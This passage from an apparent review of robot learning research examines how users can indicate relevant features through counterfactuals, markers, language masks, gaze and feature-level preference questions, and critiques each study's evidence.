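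In a pilot, five people each did five VIMA tasks without counterfactuals, and none identified the relevant features above chance. According to the appendix, two people named too many features because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects mattered, but they added the colours. The other three named too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the target's colour but left out its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything other than a pan.

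The pilot is better evidence that people struggle to list what matters without seeing alternatives. Peng and colleagues present it as a test of whether people can tell why a policy failed, but they scored the answers against the features relevant to the task, and both examples concern the meaning of an instruction. Five people are too few to show how common either error is.

The main study had 20 participants and 12 tasks. Each task changed an object's feature, added a distracting object, or changed something outside the list, such as the goal's location. Participants then named the cause of the failure. If an object had changed, an answer was correct only if it named both the object and the feature. If the change was outside the list, the correct answer was "none". Across 240 responses, participants who saw counterfactuals were more accurate in all three simulations (p < .001 in each). The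 improvement was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most features to choose from.

It is unclear whether each participant saw one condition or both. Peng and colleagues call the design between-subjects, which would mean one, but they describe participants answering from the failed behaviour alone, then seeing a counterfactual and answering the same questions again. The total of 240 equals 20 people times 12 tasks, which fits either one answer per person and task or 240 pairs of answers. If there were two separate groups, chance differences between the roughly ten people in each could affect the comparison. If everyone answered twice, some of the improvement could come from having a second try. In both cases, each person gave many answers, but the chi-squared test treats answers as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

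The comparison also gives the counterfactual group a large advantage. Their counterfactual differs from the failed scene in the feature they have to name, so they can succeed by spotting the difference between two pictures. The method would work this way in practice, which is useful, but the result is weaker evidence that people come to understand the policy. In MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*, Peng says that "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning", which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

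*ACTER* (2024) found no such benefit in a driving task. Participants saw simulated highway crashes along with explanations that showed the driver acting differently beforehand. Only one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented each crash. The two groups corrected 17.03% and 18.5% of the failures, and the paper concluded that counterfactual explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct them. This result is compatible with the earlier one because working out a sequence of driving actions is much harder than noticing that a mug has changed from glass to ceramic.

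### Whether people protected what they wanted

The researchers gave participants in the main study their goals. In tasks with a changed object or a new distractor, the change was irrelevant to the goal half the time (such as "go to any goal") and mattered the other half (such as "go to the yellow goal"). When it mattered, participants correctly rejected the proposed invariance 79% of the time. Their answers differed significantly between the two kinds of goal (p < .001), so they weren't simply approving or rejecting everything.

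This is the study's only direct evidence about wishes, and the participants had just read those wishes. Someone told to reach the yellow goal can infer from the sentence that colour matters, so an error rate of about 21% is rather high. The study doesn't show whether people with goals of their own would do better, because they care about the outcome, or worse, because they may never have considered whether a glass mug counts.

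An oracle, an automatic demonstrator that always performed the task correctly, also gave the demonstrations in place of the user. The study therefore did not test the whole cycle, in which the same person fails to get the mug, demonstrates the task, answers questions and then uses the retrained robot. A real user's demonstration could be clumsy or take an unusual route, and the search might then find no matching edit, or the wrong one.

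### Retraining with better and worse answers

Peng and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing which features to vary in the copied demonstrations:

- at random, without human feedback;
- from the answers of people who had seen only the failed behaviour;
- from the answers of people who had also seen counterfactuals;
- from perfect feedback, which always picks the correct feature.

The researchers tested each retrained policy on ten new tasks with the desired goal. More accurate feedback made learning more efficient, and perfect feedback set the upper limit. According to MIT EECS, the method learned faster than the other techniques in all three simulations and needed fewer demonstrations from users. The researchers left tests on real robots for later.

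The two human conditions were partly simulated. For each condition, the researchers varied the correct feature in the same share of cases that people had got right, and a random feature in the rest. This shows the value of accuracy, but it replaces people's mistakes with random ones. Real mistakes may be systematic, as in the pilot, where three of five people overlooked the same kind of feature.

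More importantly, the comparison includes only changes that were actually irrelevant. A wrong answer in these cases wastes copies on the wrong feature, but the experiment did not measure the harm when a user calls a relevant feature irrelevant.

### What a wrong "irrelevant" does to the data

When the user answers "the colour doesn't matter", the system assumes that they would act the same way for every colour, so it doesn't need to ask about each one. If the assumption is true, the recoloured copies of the demonstration remove any correlation between colour and action, so relying on colour doesn't help the policy predict the action. One demonstration and one answer then replace dozens of demonstrations.

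Suppose instead that a user wants the VIMA robot to pick up only green blocks. The user demonstrates with a green block and mistakenly calls colour irrelevant. With 81 colours, the retraining data contain 1 correct example and 80 in which the robot picks up a block it should leave alone. Every example with a red block gives the same wrong action, so the errors don't average out. The policy can fit the new data perfectly, but it learns to ignore a causal feature, which is the reverse of causal confusion.

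A user who wrongly called colour irrelevant can still correct the mistake after seeing the robot take a red block. The published algorithm starts a new retraining set in each round, so the false copies are no longer in the data, although their effect on the policy remains. But if the user now says that colour matters, the correction is a single demonstration, compared with 80 false ones in the previous round. Wrongly calling colour relevant does less harm, because the system makes no copies, though the user may have to demonstrate again with other colours.

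The 79% figure gives a rough idea of how often the costly mistake might happen. Assume that half of the changed features matter, that users wrongly accept the invariance in 21% of those cases, and that they never make the opposite mistake. Then the share of "irrelevant" answers that are wrong is

0.5 × 0.21 / (0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. If users sometimes reject an invariance they would want, the share is higher. A system could show the user a few of the copies before training on them, and a picture of the robot lifting a red block might well prompt a correction. The published method has no such step.

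Peng and colleagues treat a feature as either fixed at one value or free to take any value, so their question to the user can't capture some preferences. They acknowledge, for example, that a user may accept blue and green but not red.

Even if a user truthfully says what they want, the altered copies of a demonstration can be bad because the original movement may not work on the changed object. An owner who would accept any mug may sincerely say that shape doesn't matter, but a hand movement that grasps a handle fails on a mug without one. *Physical AI* makes this distinction for edited recordings in general. Recolouring a counter can leave the original action valid, whereas changing the shape of a cup may invalidate the grasp. Peng and colleagues define an irrelevant change as one that leaves the desired behaviour the same, which covers both the user's preferences and the physical movement,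 but a user who is asked "should this matter?" may answer only about the outcome.

### The list, the editor and the search

The system can find only causes that are on its list of features. Peng and colleagues assume that this list contains some of the relevant features, though not necessarily all of them, and that the system knows all the possible edits. Someone would have to supply such a list for a cluttered kitchen, and the researchers admit that this may be difficult.

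The search tests every edit by running the policy. In VIMA, with all four possible objects present, there are 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 ways to change one shape or colour, and about 79,000 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues made the search manageable by using privileged information about the order of the objects and by first checking whether an object's presence affected the policy. They suggest gradient-based search, or learning from earlier tasks which edits are likely to work. A real robot can't physically try out a scene that exists only as an edited image, so it would need a simulator or a model that predicts how the scene would change as it acts.

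### Generative editing without the question

Image and video models have since made it much more realistic to assume that the editor exists. ROSIE, an early example, edits recorded robot images from text prompts. *Physical AI* describes an experiment in which ROSIE replaced a drawer with a sink in 779 recordings of a robot putting down a can. The resulting policy succeeded in 60% of attempts at a real sink, compared with 0% without the edits.

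*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) redraws whole recordings with a video model and keeps the original actions. A vision-language model picks one attribute to vary, such as an object's colour or the background, and rewrites the instruction to match. In one test, a robot trained on 100 demonstrations with only black objects failed all 40 attempts with objects in other colours. Adding the edited copies to its training data raised its success rate to 47.5%.

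Colour was irrelevant in that test, but in another it determined the task. The recordings showed a robot picking up a red cube, and the copies showed a blue cube with an instruction that named the blue one. The robot then faced both cubes and had to take the blue one. The retrained policy succeeded in 9 of 21 attempts, compared with none for the policy trained on the recordings alone. On the original task, the retrained policy succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. If the instruction had still said "red", the same copies would have taught the robot to accept a blue cube. Rewriting the instruction prevents this error only when the instruction includes what the user wants, and an instruction like "get my mug" doesn't mention glass.

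In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer from the task description which objects must stay unchanged. Their system keeps those objects and the robot as they were and replaces the table surface or the surroundings. On three real tasks, replacing half of the recordings with edited ones raised success from 18.0% to 45.3% when unfamiliar objects lay nearby, and from 66.7% to 76.7% in the familiar setting. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, but they trained only one policy per task and training recipe.

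Tandon and colleagues also tested crude visual noise outside the protected areas. With unfamiliar objects nearby, this reached 52.0%, about the same as RoboEngine, an earlier generative method, at 53.3%. Their system reached 66.0% in that comparison, but with more data. Realistic images may therefore matter less than the choice of what to protect, which Peng and colleagues give to the user.

Other systems leave that decision to developers:

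- *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) adds distracting objects to real images and treats them as irrelevant by definition.
- *RoboAug* (2026) adds 250 generated trajectories to 50 real ones and tests the policy with new backgrounds, lighting and distractors.
- *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) varies the table, lighting, background and even the identity of the target object. It generates new videos from the edited images and checks whether the robot's motion fits the instruction.
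- *Real2Edit2Real* (2025) generates demonstrations with new spatial arrangements, where copying the old actions would send the arm to the wrong place.

A developer's fixed assumptions about what is irrelevant can be wrong even for typical users. *IA-VLA* (2025) points out that an earlier method paints irrelevant objects out of the image, although the robot may need to see duplicates of the target to identify it. If the instruction is "take the second cup from the left", the robot needs to see the other cups to know which one to take.

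None of these systems prompts the end user to say which factors may vary. *CRAFT* (2026) comes closest, since whoever runs it can switch on any subset of its edits, including object colour and background. But that person chooses among techniques and isn't asked what the robot should ignore. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) takes corrections from users in their own words, and its learned reward continued to perform well in a user study while competing methods accumulated spurious features. But it uses the corrections to edit the features of a reward, not to decide how to alter recordings.

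Adding the question to a current video editor would take more than a change to the interface. The method of Peng and colleagues needs a counterfactual that differs in one known feature, and *ReShoot* doesn't produce one. Its video model receives only the outlines of the recorded scene, so a request for a red bowl can change the table and the walls as well. Kim and colleagues found that the parts of the image without the edited object changed at least as much as the rest. This variety probably helps make a policy robust, but if the policy succeeds in such a scene, neither the system nor the user can tell which change made it succeed.

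## Marking what matters while demonstrating a task

After a policy fails, *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* asks the user which features matter. A demonstrator can also point out what matters while showing the task, which leaves fewer questions for later. Each demonstration then takes a little more effort, and the learner needs a way to use the marks or words in training.

### Markers and spoken instructions

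In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the demonstrator uses physical markers and speech to show what matters. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to put a coffee cup under a coffee machine, and a bowl always stands next to the cup. The movements alone don't show whether the robot should reach for the cup or for the spot beside the bowl. So the person first sticks a small marker on the cup, printed with a pattern that lets the camera measure the marker's position and orientation. During the demonstration, the person also says things like "pick up the cup". Speech is useful for features that the marker can't measure, such as whether a light on the machine is on.

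Software transcribes the speech, and a segmentation model (a network that locates objects in images) draws a box around each object the person mentioned or marked. The system then makes a copy of every image with everything outside the boxes blacked out. It also paints the markers out of the images, because they won't be there when the robot works alone.

An encoder f compresses each masked image into a short list of numbers, and a policy predicts the demonstrator's action from that list. Part of the list has to reproduce the marker readings, while the rest can hold anything else that helps to predict the action. The training loss is the usual behavioural cloning loss plus a penalty for errors in the markers' predicted positions and orientations.

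The researchers then freeze the encoder and train another network, c, to produce the same numbers from the full image. It minimises

L_causal = Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²,

where x is the state of the robot's own joints, y is the full image and y′ is its masked copy. In use, c replaces f, so the robot needs no markers, speech or segmentation.

This last step can reintroduce the original problem. The input to the network c includes the bowl again, so if the bowl was always beside the cup, c can learn to locate the cup by finding the bowl. To address this, CIVIL can optionally use what Dai and colleagues call play data, which are images of new arrangements with markers and spoken prompts but no demonstrated actions. These are easier to collect than demonstrations, and they break the correlation if someone moves the cup and bowl separately.

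Marking an object also doesn't show which of its attributes matters. If the larger of two cubes always has the same colour, marking it keeps both its size and its colour in the masked image. The person would have to say that size was the reason, as people can when they give reasons for their comparisons.

Dai and colleagues claim to prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs to the policy, but their formula implies only linear growth. For a linear policy with d inputs and N samples, they derive the same variance for each weight, proportional to 1/N. The total squared error is then proportional to d/N, so N only has to grow in proportion to d to keep the error constant. Using fewer inputs still reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but by much less than if the growth were exponential.

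### CIVIL on simulated and real robots

Dai and colleagues first tested CIVIL in CALVIN, a simulated table with coloured blocks, a drawer and a sliding door. The baselines were ordinary behavioural cloning and four methods that use self-supervised image features, detected objects or a pretrained vision-language model. In one task, the arm had to pick up a red block that was on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations but could be anywhere in the tests. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the centre, whereas the baselines succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the block was on the left or right, the baselines succeeded more than 50% of the time and CIVIL more than 80%.

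CIVIL had an extra advantage in this task because it had as much play data as demonstration data, and the play data showed the block in random places with its position labelled. Some of those places were presumably near the centre. One baseline also trained on the play images, but no baseline received the position labels. The gap at the centre may therefore be due as much to the additional position data as to the information that the block mattered.

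Another simulated task used no play data. The arm had to open the drawer if a light was on and move the sliding door if the light was off. CIVIL learned this from 40 demonstrations and did significantly better than the four more elaborate baselines. Ordinary cloning did surprisingly well, and the researchers report no significant advantage for CIVIL over it.

The tests on a real arm used objects that were correlated in the demonstrations but not in the tests:

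| Task | What should guide the robot | What accompanied it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | The contents of the pan | A tomato can with vegetables, a sauce bottle with meat |
| Press a button | The red button | A yellow cup behind the button |
| Pick up a cup | The cup | A bowl in front of the cup |
| Pull a bowl to the centre | The bowl | An eggplant in the bowl and a carrot in front of it |

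An expert gave 10 demonstrations for the button task and 20 for each of the others. CIVIL had a significantly higher success rate on all four tasks than two alternatives, FiLM and Task-VIOLA. FiLM adjusts the policy's visual features according to the instruction. Task-VIOLA receives cut-out images of the relevant objects in training and in use, yet it succeeded less than 15% of the time. Dai and colleagues suggest that features from the whole image, which it also receives, distracted it, and that its segmentation often lost an object once the gripper touched it. This failure is a good reason to build robots that don't need segmentation in use, but it also makes Task-VIOLA a weak comparison. These four tasks had no ordinary cloning baseline.

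In a user study, ten students, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, taught a robot arm to carry a cup to a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech and five minutes to teach without them, and half started with each method. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. Participants gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and about 11 without.

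The researchers pooled the participants' data and trained each method on seven minutes of it, which gave CIVIL 13 demonstrations and cloning 15. Averaged over three training runs, CIVIL's success rate in nine test arrangements was more than 77%, compared with about 40% for cloning. So spending time on marking helped more than recording two extra demonstrations.

It is less clear why CIVIL did better than plain cloning. The cup always started in the same place, but the clone failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The other objects on the table moved around and may have confused the clone. But precise position labels would also help if the gripper only needed better aim, and the study can't separate these explanations because it compared the whole CIVIL package with plain cloning. The study also pooled users' data, so no robot depended on one person's marks alone,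 and the results give little evidence about what happens when one user forgets to mark something.

### A language model's mask and a penalty

A demonstrator may give only an instruction and let a language model infer from it which features matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) does this for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. In the paper, a robot arm carries a mug past a person, a table and a laptop. Twelve of the 19 numbers in its state give the gripper's position and rotation, and the other seven give the positions of the person, laptop and table.

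Each demonstration comes with an instruction ℓ, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers and returns a mask m, with a 1 for each relevant component and a 0 for each irrelevant one. The reward model r(s | ℓ) gives a score to state s under that instruction. Its basic training assumes that people choose a path with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Masked IRL adds the masking loss

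L_mask = E[Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|],

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random number between 0 and 1 added to component j. The inner sum covers the components, the outer sum covers the states on a path, and E is the average over demonstrations. The factor 1 − mⱼ is 0 for a relevant component, so only responses to irrelevant components add to the loss. The total loss is L_IRL + λL_mask, with λ = 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

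This example uses a simplified state with four components, the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", and a reward that is a weighted sum of the components. The weights below are invented. Since the random number averages 0.5, the average change in reward is half the size of the weight.

| Component | Mask | Weight | Average change in reward | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
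| Distance to person | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Height above table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt of mug | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected loss for each state is 0.8. If the distances to the laptop and the person were always equal in the training data, weights of 3.2 and 0 would fit the demonstrations just as well as 2.0 and 1.2. But they would reduce the masking loss from 0.8 to 0.2, so training favours the reward that ignores the person.

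Like the recoloured copies in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, the loss trains a system not to respond to changes in an irrelevant feature. Changing a number is much easier than editing an image. However, the method needs a state whose numbers have known meanings, and a camera image has no separate number for the laptop's position.

### Clarifying an instruction with the demonstration

People often leave out part of an instruction. "Stay away" omits the object to avoid, and "Table" omits whether to approach or avoid the table. GPT-5 therefore receives the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, with a prompt to describe how the demonstration differs from the shortest path and write one or two complete instructions. If the demonstrated path stays farther from the table than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table".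 GPT-4o then produces the mask from the clarified instruction.

Here the instruction and the path each narrow the possible interpretations of the other. Sometimes the two together are still ambiguous. For example, a path that rises over the laptop also gets farther from the table. The researchers' prompt handles this case with a fixed rule, which tells the model to consider vertical distance for the table and horizontal distance for the laptop. A user who raised the mug to protect the laptop would therefore get the wrong clarification.

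Hwang and colleagues tested clarification on six simple preferences, each about the distance to one object. The correct instruction was among the model's answers 76.4% of the time. They also measured the errors in the masks:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Precision is the share of components marked relevant that were relevant. Recall is the share of relevant components that the mask kept. With clear instructions, about a fifth of the marked components were irrelevant, but the masks missed no relevant components. Clarifying a vague instruction removed many false positives but did not improve recall. Recall was slightly lower after clarification, by about one standard error, and the masks still missed about 12% of the relevant components. The perfect recall was measured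 on instructions about one object each, so it may not hold for instructions that combine four or five preferences.

### Learning from fewer demonstrations

The main simulation used five features: the distances to the table, laptop, person and person's face, and the mug's orientation. Each could be desirable, undesirable or irrelevant, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where all five are irrelevant. The researchers trained the reward models on 40 preferences and fine-tuned them on 30 new ones. They then measured how often a model picked the better of two unseen paths, with the objects in new positions.

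Masked IRL matched or outperformed a reward model that received the instruction but no mask. The unmasked model needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable performance. When the original instructions were vague, Masked IRL trained on clarified versions scored 21.4% higher on new preferences than the unmasked model trained on the vague ones. The two models in that comparison differed in both the mask and the wording of the instructions. The comparison also favours clarification, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of GPT-5's answers, and a user without the correct answers couldn't identify that round.

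Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by moving a real robot arm by hand. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded test paths and measured how far the choice fell short of the best path. On new preferences, GPT-4o's masks reduced this shortfall by 44.8% relative to the unmasked model, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%. The language-model masks provided most of the benefit of perfect masks, but better answers about what was relevant would have reduced the shortfall considerably further. The researchers gave the experts the preferences to demonstrate, so the experiment didn't test whether the masks captured anyone's own wishes.

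### Demonstrator or language model

In CIVIL, the demonstrator identifies what is relevant, and software only has to find the named objects. Masked IRL instead uses a language model to infer what is relevant from the demonstrator's instruction. This saves the demonstrator effort, but the model can miss preferences that the instruction leaves out. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" may also want the mug kept upright. A language model that follows the instruction literally would mark the mug's rotation as irrelevant, even if the demonstrator held the mug level throughout.

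Language models can pick out the relevant features well when the meaning of a task is common knowledge. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, asked GPT-4 which types of object and which colours mattered for tasks such as picking up "something to drink water out of". They also had 18 people choose the features by hand from long lists. Policies based on GPT-4's choices performed about as well as those based on people's, and using GPT-4 took significantly less of the users' time (p < 0.001).

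Three of the researchers defined the correct features for the test. This is reasonable for drinking vessels, but it means the test measures agreement with a shared meaning, not with an individual's preference. Peng and colleagues also tested a version in which people could correct GPT-4's choices. This version performed comparably and was still faster than starting from scratch, so it seems better where preferences are personal. A language model can also shorten the list of features before the system asks the person about them.

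*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a later extension, adds an estimate of the user's preference to the query because the scene and the instruction may not contain enough information for a language model to choose the right features.

### When a relevant part is masked out

Both kinds of answer can omit something important, and the consequences depend on how the system applies the mask. Dai and colleagues note that a demonstrator may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, and suggest reminding users during the demonstration. If the demonstrator in the drawer task never mentions the light, the masked images look the same at the start of an episode whether the light is on or off, so the policy can only guess between the drawer and the door. More demonstrations won't help, and neither will the full images in the later stage of training, because the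 network c learns to reproduce features that never included the light.

The masking loss is less sensitive to mask errors. If the mask wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant in the four-component example, the weight of 2.0 adds 1.0 to the loss for each state, but the demonstrations still provide evidence for keeping that weight. Whether training keeps it depends on λ and on how strong that evidence is. Hwang and colleagues compared this with setting masked components to zero, which leaves no way to recover a wrongly masked component. Zeroing worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially with more demonstrations. The masking loss still gave better results than no mask.

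Robots that act on images face the same choice. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) uses the instruction to decide which objects to remove from the robot's view while it works. This can stop a robot from grasping a spatula instead of a spoon, but an instruction rarely mentions every object that could affect the movement. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) gives the example of an obstacle between a can and its destination. An image that shows only the can and its destination would leave out the obstacle the robot needs to move around.

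Qi and Yang therefore keep the whole image and use masks only to highlight objects, adding a learned code to the image features at those locations. In seven simulated settings with extra clutter, this raised average success to 59.7%, from 41.0% for a similar policy without masks. When they also recoloured the highlighted objects at random during training, success with unseen object colours reached 72.5%, compared with 35.1% for the best alternative. Recolouring only the highlighted objects preserves signals elsewhere in the image, such as an indicator light, but it would wrongly teach a robot that should pick up only green blocks to ignore their colour.

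Automatic masks can also locate objects inaccurately. In *PEEK* (2025), a vision-language model draws the masks along with a suggested path for the robot. The masks' intersection over union was 0.68, meaning that the overlap between the predicted and reference masks was 68% of the total area they covered. A model that predicted only masks reached 0.57. These scores don't distinguish a loose outline from a missing object, although a missing object would usually do more harm.

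### Where the demonstrator looks

Eye movements can indicate what matters without any marking or speaking. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's gaze while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. For each frame, the method turns nearby gaze points, including those from slightly earlier and later frames, into a map of where the player was looking. Training then minimises

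L = L_BC + λL_gaze,

where L_BC is the behavioural cloning loss and L_gaze is the squared difference between the gaze map and a map of where the network's image features are most active. The trained policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

When the researchers printed the previous action on the screen as a spurious feature, the method improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 27.1% across the games, compared with 17.9% for the best competing method and 32.7% for the two combined. In the normal games, the average improvement was 13.0%, the same as that of OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze data. On driving routes with unfamiliar combinations of weather and lighting, the driving score was 8.5% higher than with cloning. The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure of 179% for Atari, but this compares the method's gain with other methods' gains and can't be clearly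 derived from the published tables.

The theory behind the method assumes that spurious features don't affect where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that even experts get distracted, and they discarded episodes in which the player was distracted or performed poorly. Like a marker on an object, gaze doesn't identify which property matters, since someone looking at a cube may be checking its colour, size or position. The method also isn't designed for a policy that copies its own recent actions, as Lee's drone did, because those actions may not appear on the screen.

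## Asking which features decided a choice

A comparison shows which of two things a person prefers, but not why. Suppose someone picks one of two mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Any one or any combination of these features could have decided the choice, which leaves 63 possible explanations. Choices between texts are just as ambiguous, and a reward model receives only the choice. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), people who compare two answers from a language model consider helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together.

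The Bradley-Terry model shows why the choice says so little about individual features. Its formula can also be written as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) is again 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). People usually choose the option with the higher reward, and they make more mistakes as the two rewards get closer. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, only the total difference affects the choice. A difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 whether one feature contributes all of it, two features contribute 1 each, or one contributes 5 and another −3. More comparisons can separate these cases only if the features vary independently.

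### Adding questions about single features

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds two kinds of question to each comparison. One asks about a single feature, such as "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" The other asks the person to describe which features mattered to their choice.

The reward model gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up with weights, R(a) = Σⱼ θⱼRⱼ(aⱼ), where aⱼ is the value of feature j in mushroom a. Training minimises a joint loss,

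L = (1 − β) L_example + β L_feature.

If the person prefers mushroom a to mushroom b, L_example contains the term −log σ(R(a) − R(b)). For each feature j, L_feature contains the term −log σ(Rⱼ(aⱼ) − Rⱼ(bⱼ)) if the person prefers the value aⱼ, with aⱼ and bⱼ swapped if they prefer bⱼ. The weight β sets the balance between the two losses, and 0.5 worked best.

The answers about single features show only the direction of each preference, for example that a pleasant smell is better than a stink. The model has to learn how much smell matters compared with colour from the choices between whole mushrooms.

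Asking people which features decided a choice works only if they have preferences about features separate from their preferences about objects. Peng and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

### Swapping the features nobody mentioned

The answer to the second question also provides new training data. If the person names the features that mattered, the method treats the others as irrelevant, so swapping the two mushrooms' values of an unmentioned feature should not change the choice.

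In the paper's example, each option has two features. The person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and says that the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, mattered most. The method then swaps the second feature's values between the two options and adds the new pair to the data, in which the person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1).

The new pair rules out one possible explanation of the original choice. Someone who only wanted a low value of the second feature would also have preferred (0, 1) to (10, 2), but would have chosen (10, 1) in the new pair.

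If r of the unmentioned features differ between the two options, each of those features can be left as it is or swapped, which gives up to 2ʳ versions of the pair, including the original. If only one of six features matters, r is at most 5, so one answer yields up to 32 versions. In the experiments, each mushroom feature had three possible values. If these are equally common, two random mushrooms differ in about 3.3 of the five irrelevant features on average, and the average number of versions is about 13.

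The copies contain no new evidence from the person. They express a single statement, "nothing else mattered", as comparisons, the form of data the reward model can learn from. If the person forgot to mention a feature that matters, half of the copies have that feature swapped.

Strictly, the two pairs in the example show only that the second feature didn't outweigh the first. The first feature differs by 10 and the second by 1, so the second could still have a larger weight per unit. But training goes further than this. Let c be the part of the reward difference due to the first feature and t the part due to the second. The swap changes the sign of t, so the two versions together have a loss of

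log(1 + e^−(c + t)) + log(1 + e^−(c − t)),

which is smallest at t = 0. With c = 2, the loss is 0.25 at t = 0 and 0.36 at t = 1. The swaps therefore work like a penalty on every feature the person leaves out, and this can remove a real but minor preference even when all the labels are correct.

### Simulated and human mushroom foragers

Peng and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users who answered every question correctly. They created two rewards in which one mushroom feature mattered, two in which three did, and two in which all six did. They then tested ordinary comparisons alone, with added questions about single features, with added swaps, and with both. For each, they measured the probability that the learned reward assigned to the truly best option.

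The full method learned an accurate reward from the fewest pairs, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as one would expect of the swaps, since a reward with one relevant feature leaves five to swap. Peng and colleagues write that both additions helped for all three kinds of reward. That claim is odd for the swaps when all six features matter, because a perfect user would mention all six and leave nothing to swap.

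The results also give the number of mushroom pairs, not the number of answers. Someone who compares two mushrooms and then each of their six features gives seven answers instead of one, so fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean less work.

Peng and colleagues also tested the method with 36 people recruited online, assigning 12 to each of three conditions: ordinary comparisons, comparisons with questions about single features, and the full method with descriptions. Each participant answered 30 questions, five for each of the six rewards from the simulations. As in the simulations, the rewards learned with the full method performed best, especially when few features mattered.

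| Compared with ordinary comparisons | Questions about single features | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

The paper gives no times in minutes. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that descriptions add no effort. It is also puzzling that the group using the full method was less burdened than the group with less to do, because the paper describes the full method as adding descriptions to the questions about single features. Perhaps participants using the full method only compared the features they had named.

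The researchers gave participants each reward function and trained them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from it, so the participants were not using their own preferences. Someone who can see the weights can tell which features have no effect. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a preference they already know exactly, but not whether they can work out which features drive their own choices.

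### What silence means

People may leave a feature out of a description because it is obvious, because it is the same in both options, or because it is hard to put into words, like the way a robot arm moves. If we infer that an unmentioned feature doesn't matter, we treat all of these omissions as indifference.

Peng and colleagues limit this problem by swapping only the values that occur in the pair. This assumes only that an unmentioned feature didn't matter for these values in this choice. They also considered letting the feature take any possible value, which would assume that it never matters. For example, if a traveller choosing between flights at $200 and $210 says the airline decided it, we learn little about how they would feel about a $2,000 flight.

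The cautious version can't introduce errors through a feature with the same value in both options, because swapping equal values changes nothing. If both mushrooms are fresh and nobody mentions freshness, the bolder version would create pairs in which a rotten mushroom is preferred to a fresh one. It would also create far more data. With five unmentioned features and three values each, it would produce 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations for the two mushrooms, compared with at most 32 for the cautious version.

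The cautious version still fails when the two options differ in an obvious feature. Suppose a traveller prefers a cheap JetBlue flight to an expensive Delta flight and says "because it's JetBlue". The swap adds a pair in which the traveller prefers an expensive JetBlue flight to a cheap Delta one, but the traveller may not have that preference.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence on what people leave out of their requests. In a two-player game, one player received preferences about eight features of flights, and the other had to book flights for that player. The 2,568 messages collected tended to mention the most extreme preferences, and some contained only enough information to identify the right flight. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that a request for "the JetBlue flight" doesn't show that the user is indifferent to price.

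Asking repeatedly doesn't solve this, because players often mentioned the same prominent features each round. Their flight choices, however, kept adding information about all the features.

Lin and colleagues inferred people's preferences both from what a message said about them and from which flight it referred to. Their model learned from the data which messages people send for a given set of preferences, so it could interpret what a message left out according to people's actual habits. The inferred preferences identified the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% using only what the message said about preferences and 52.8% using only the flight.

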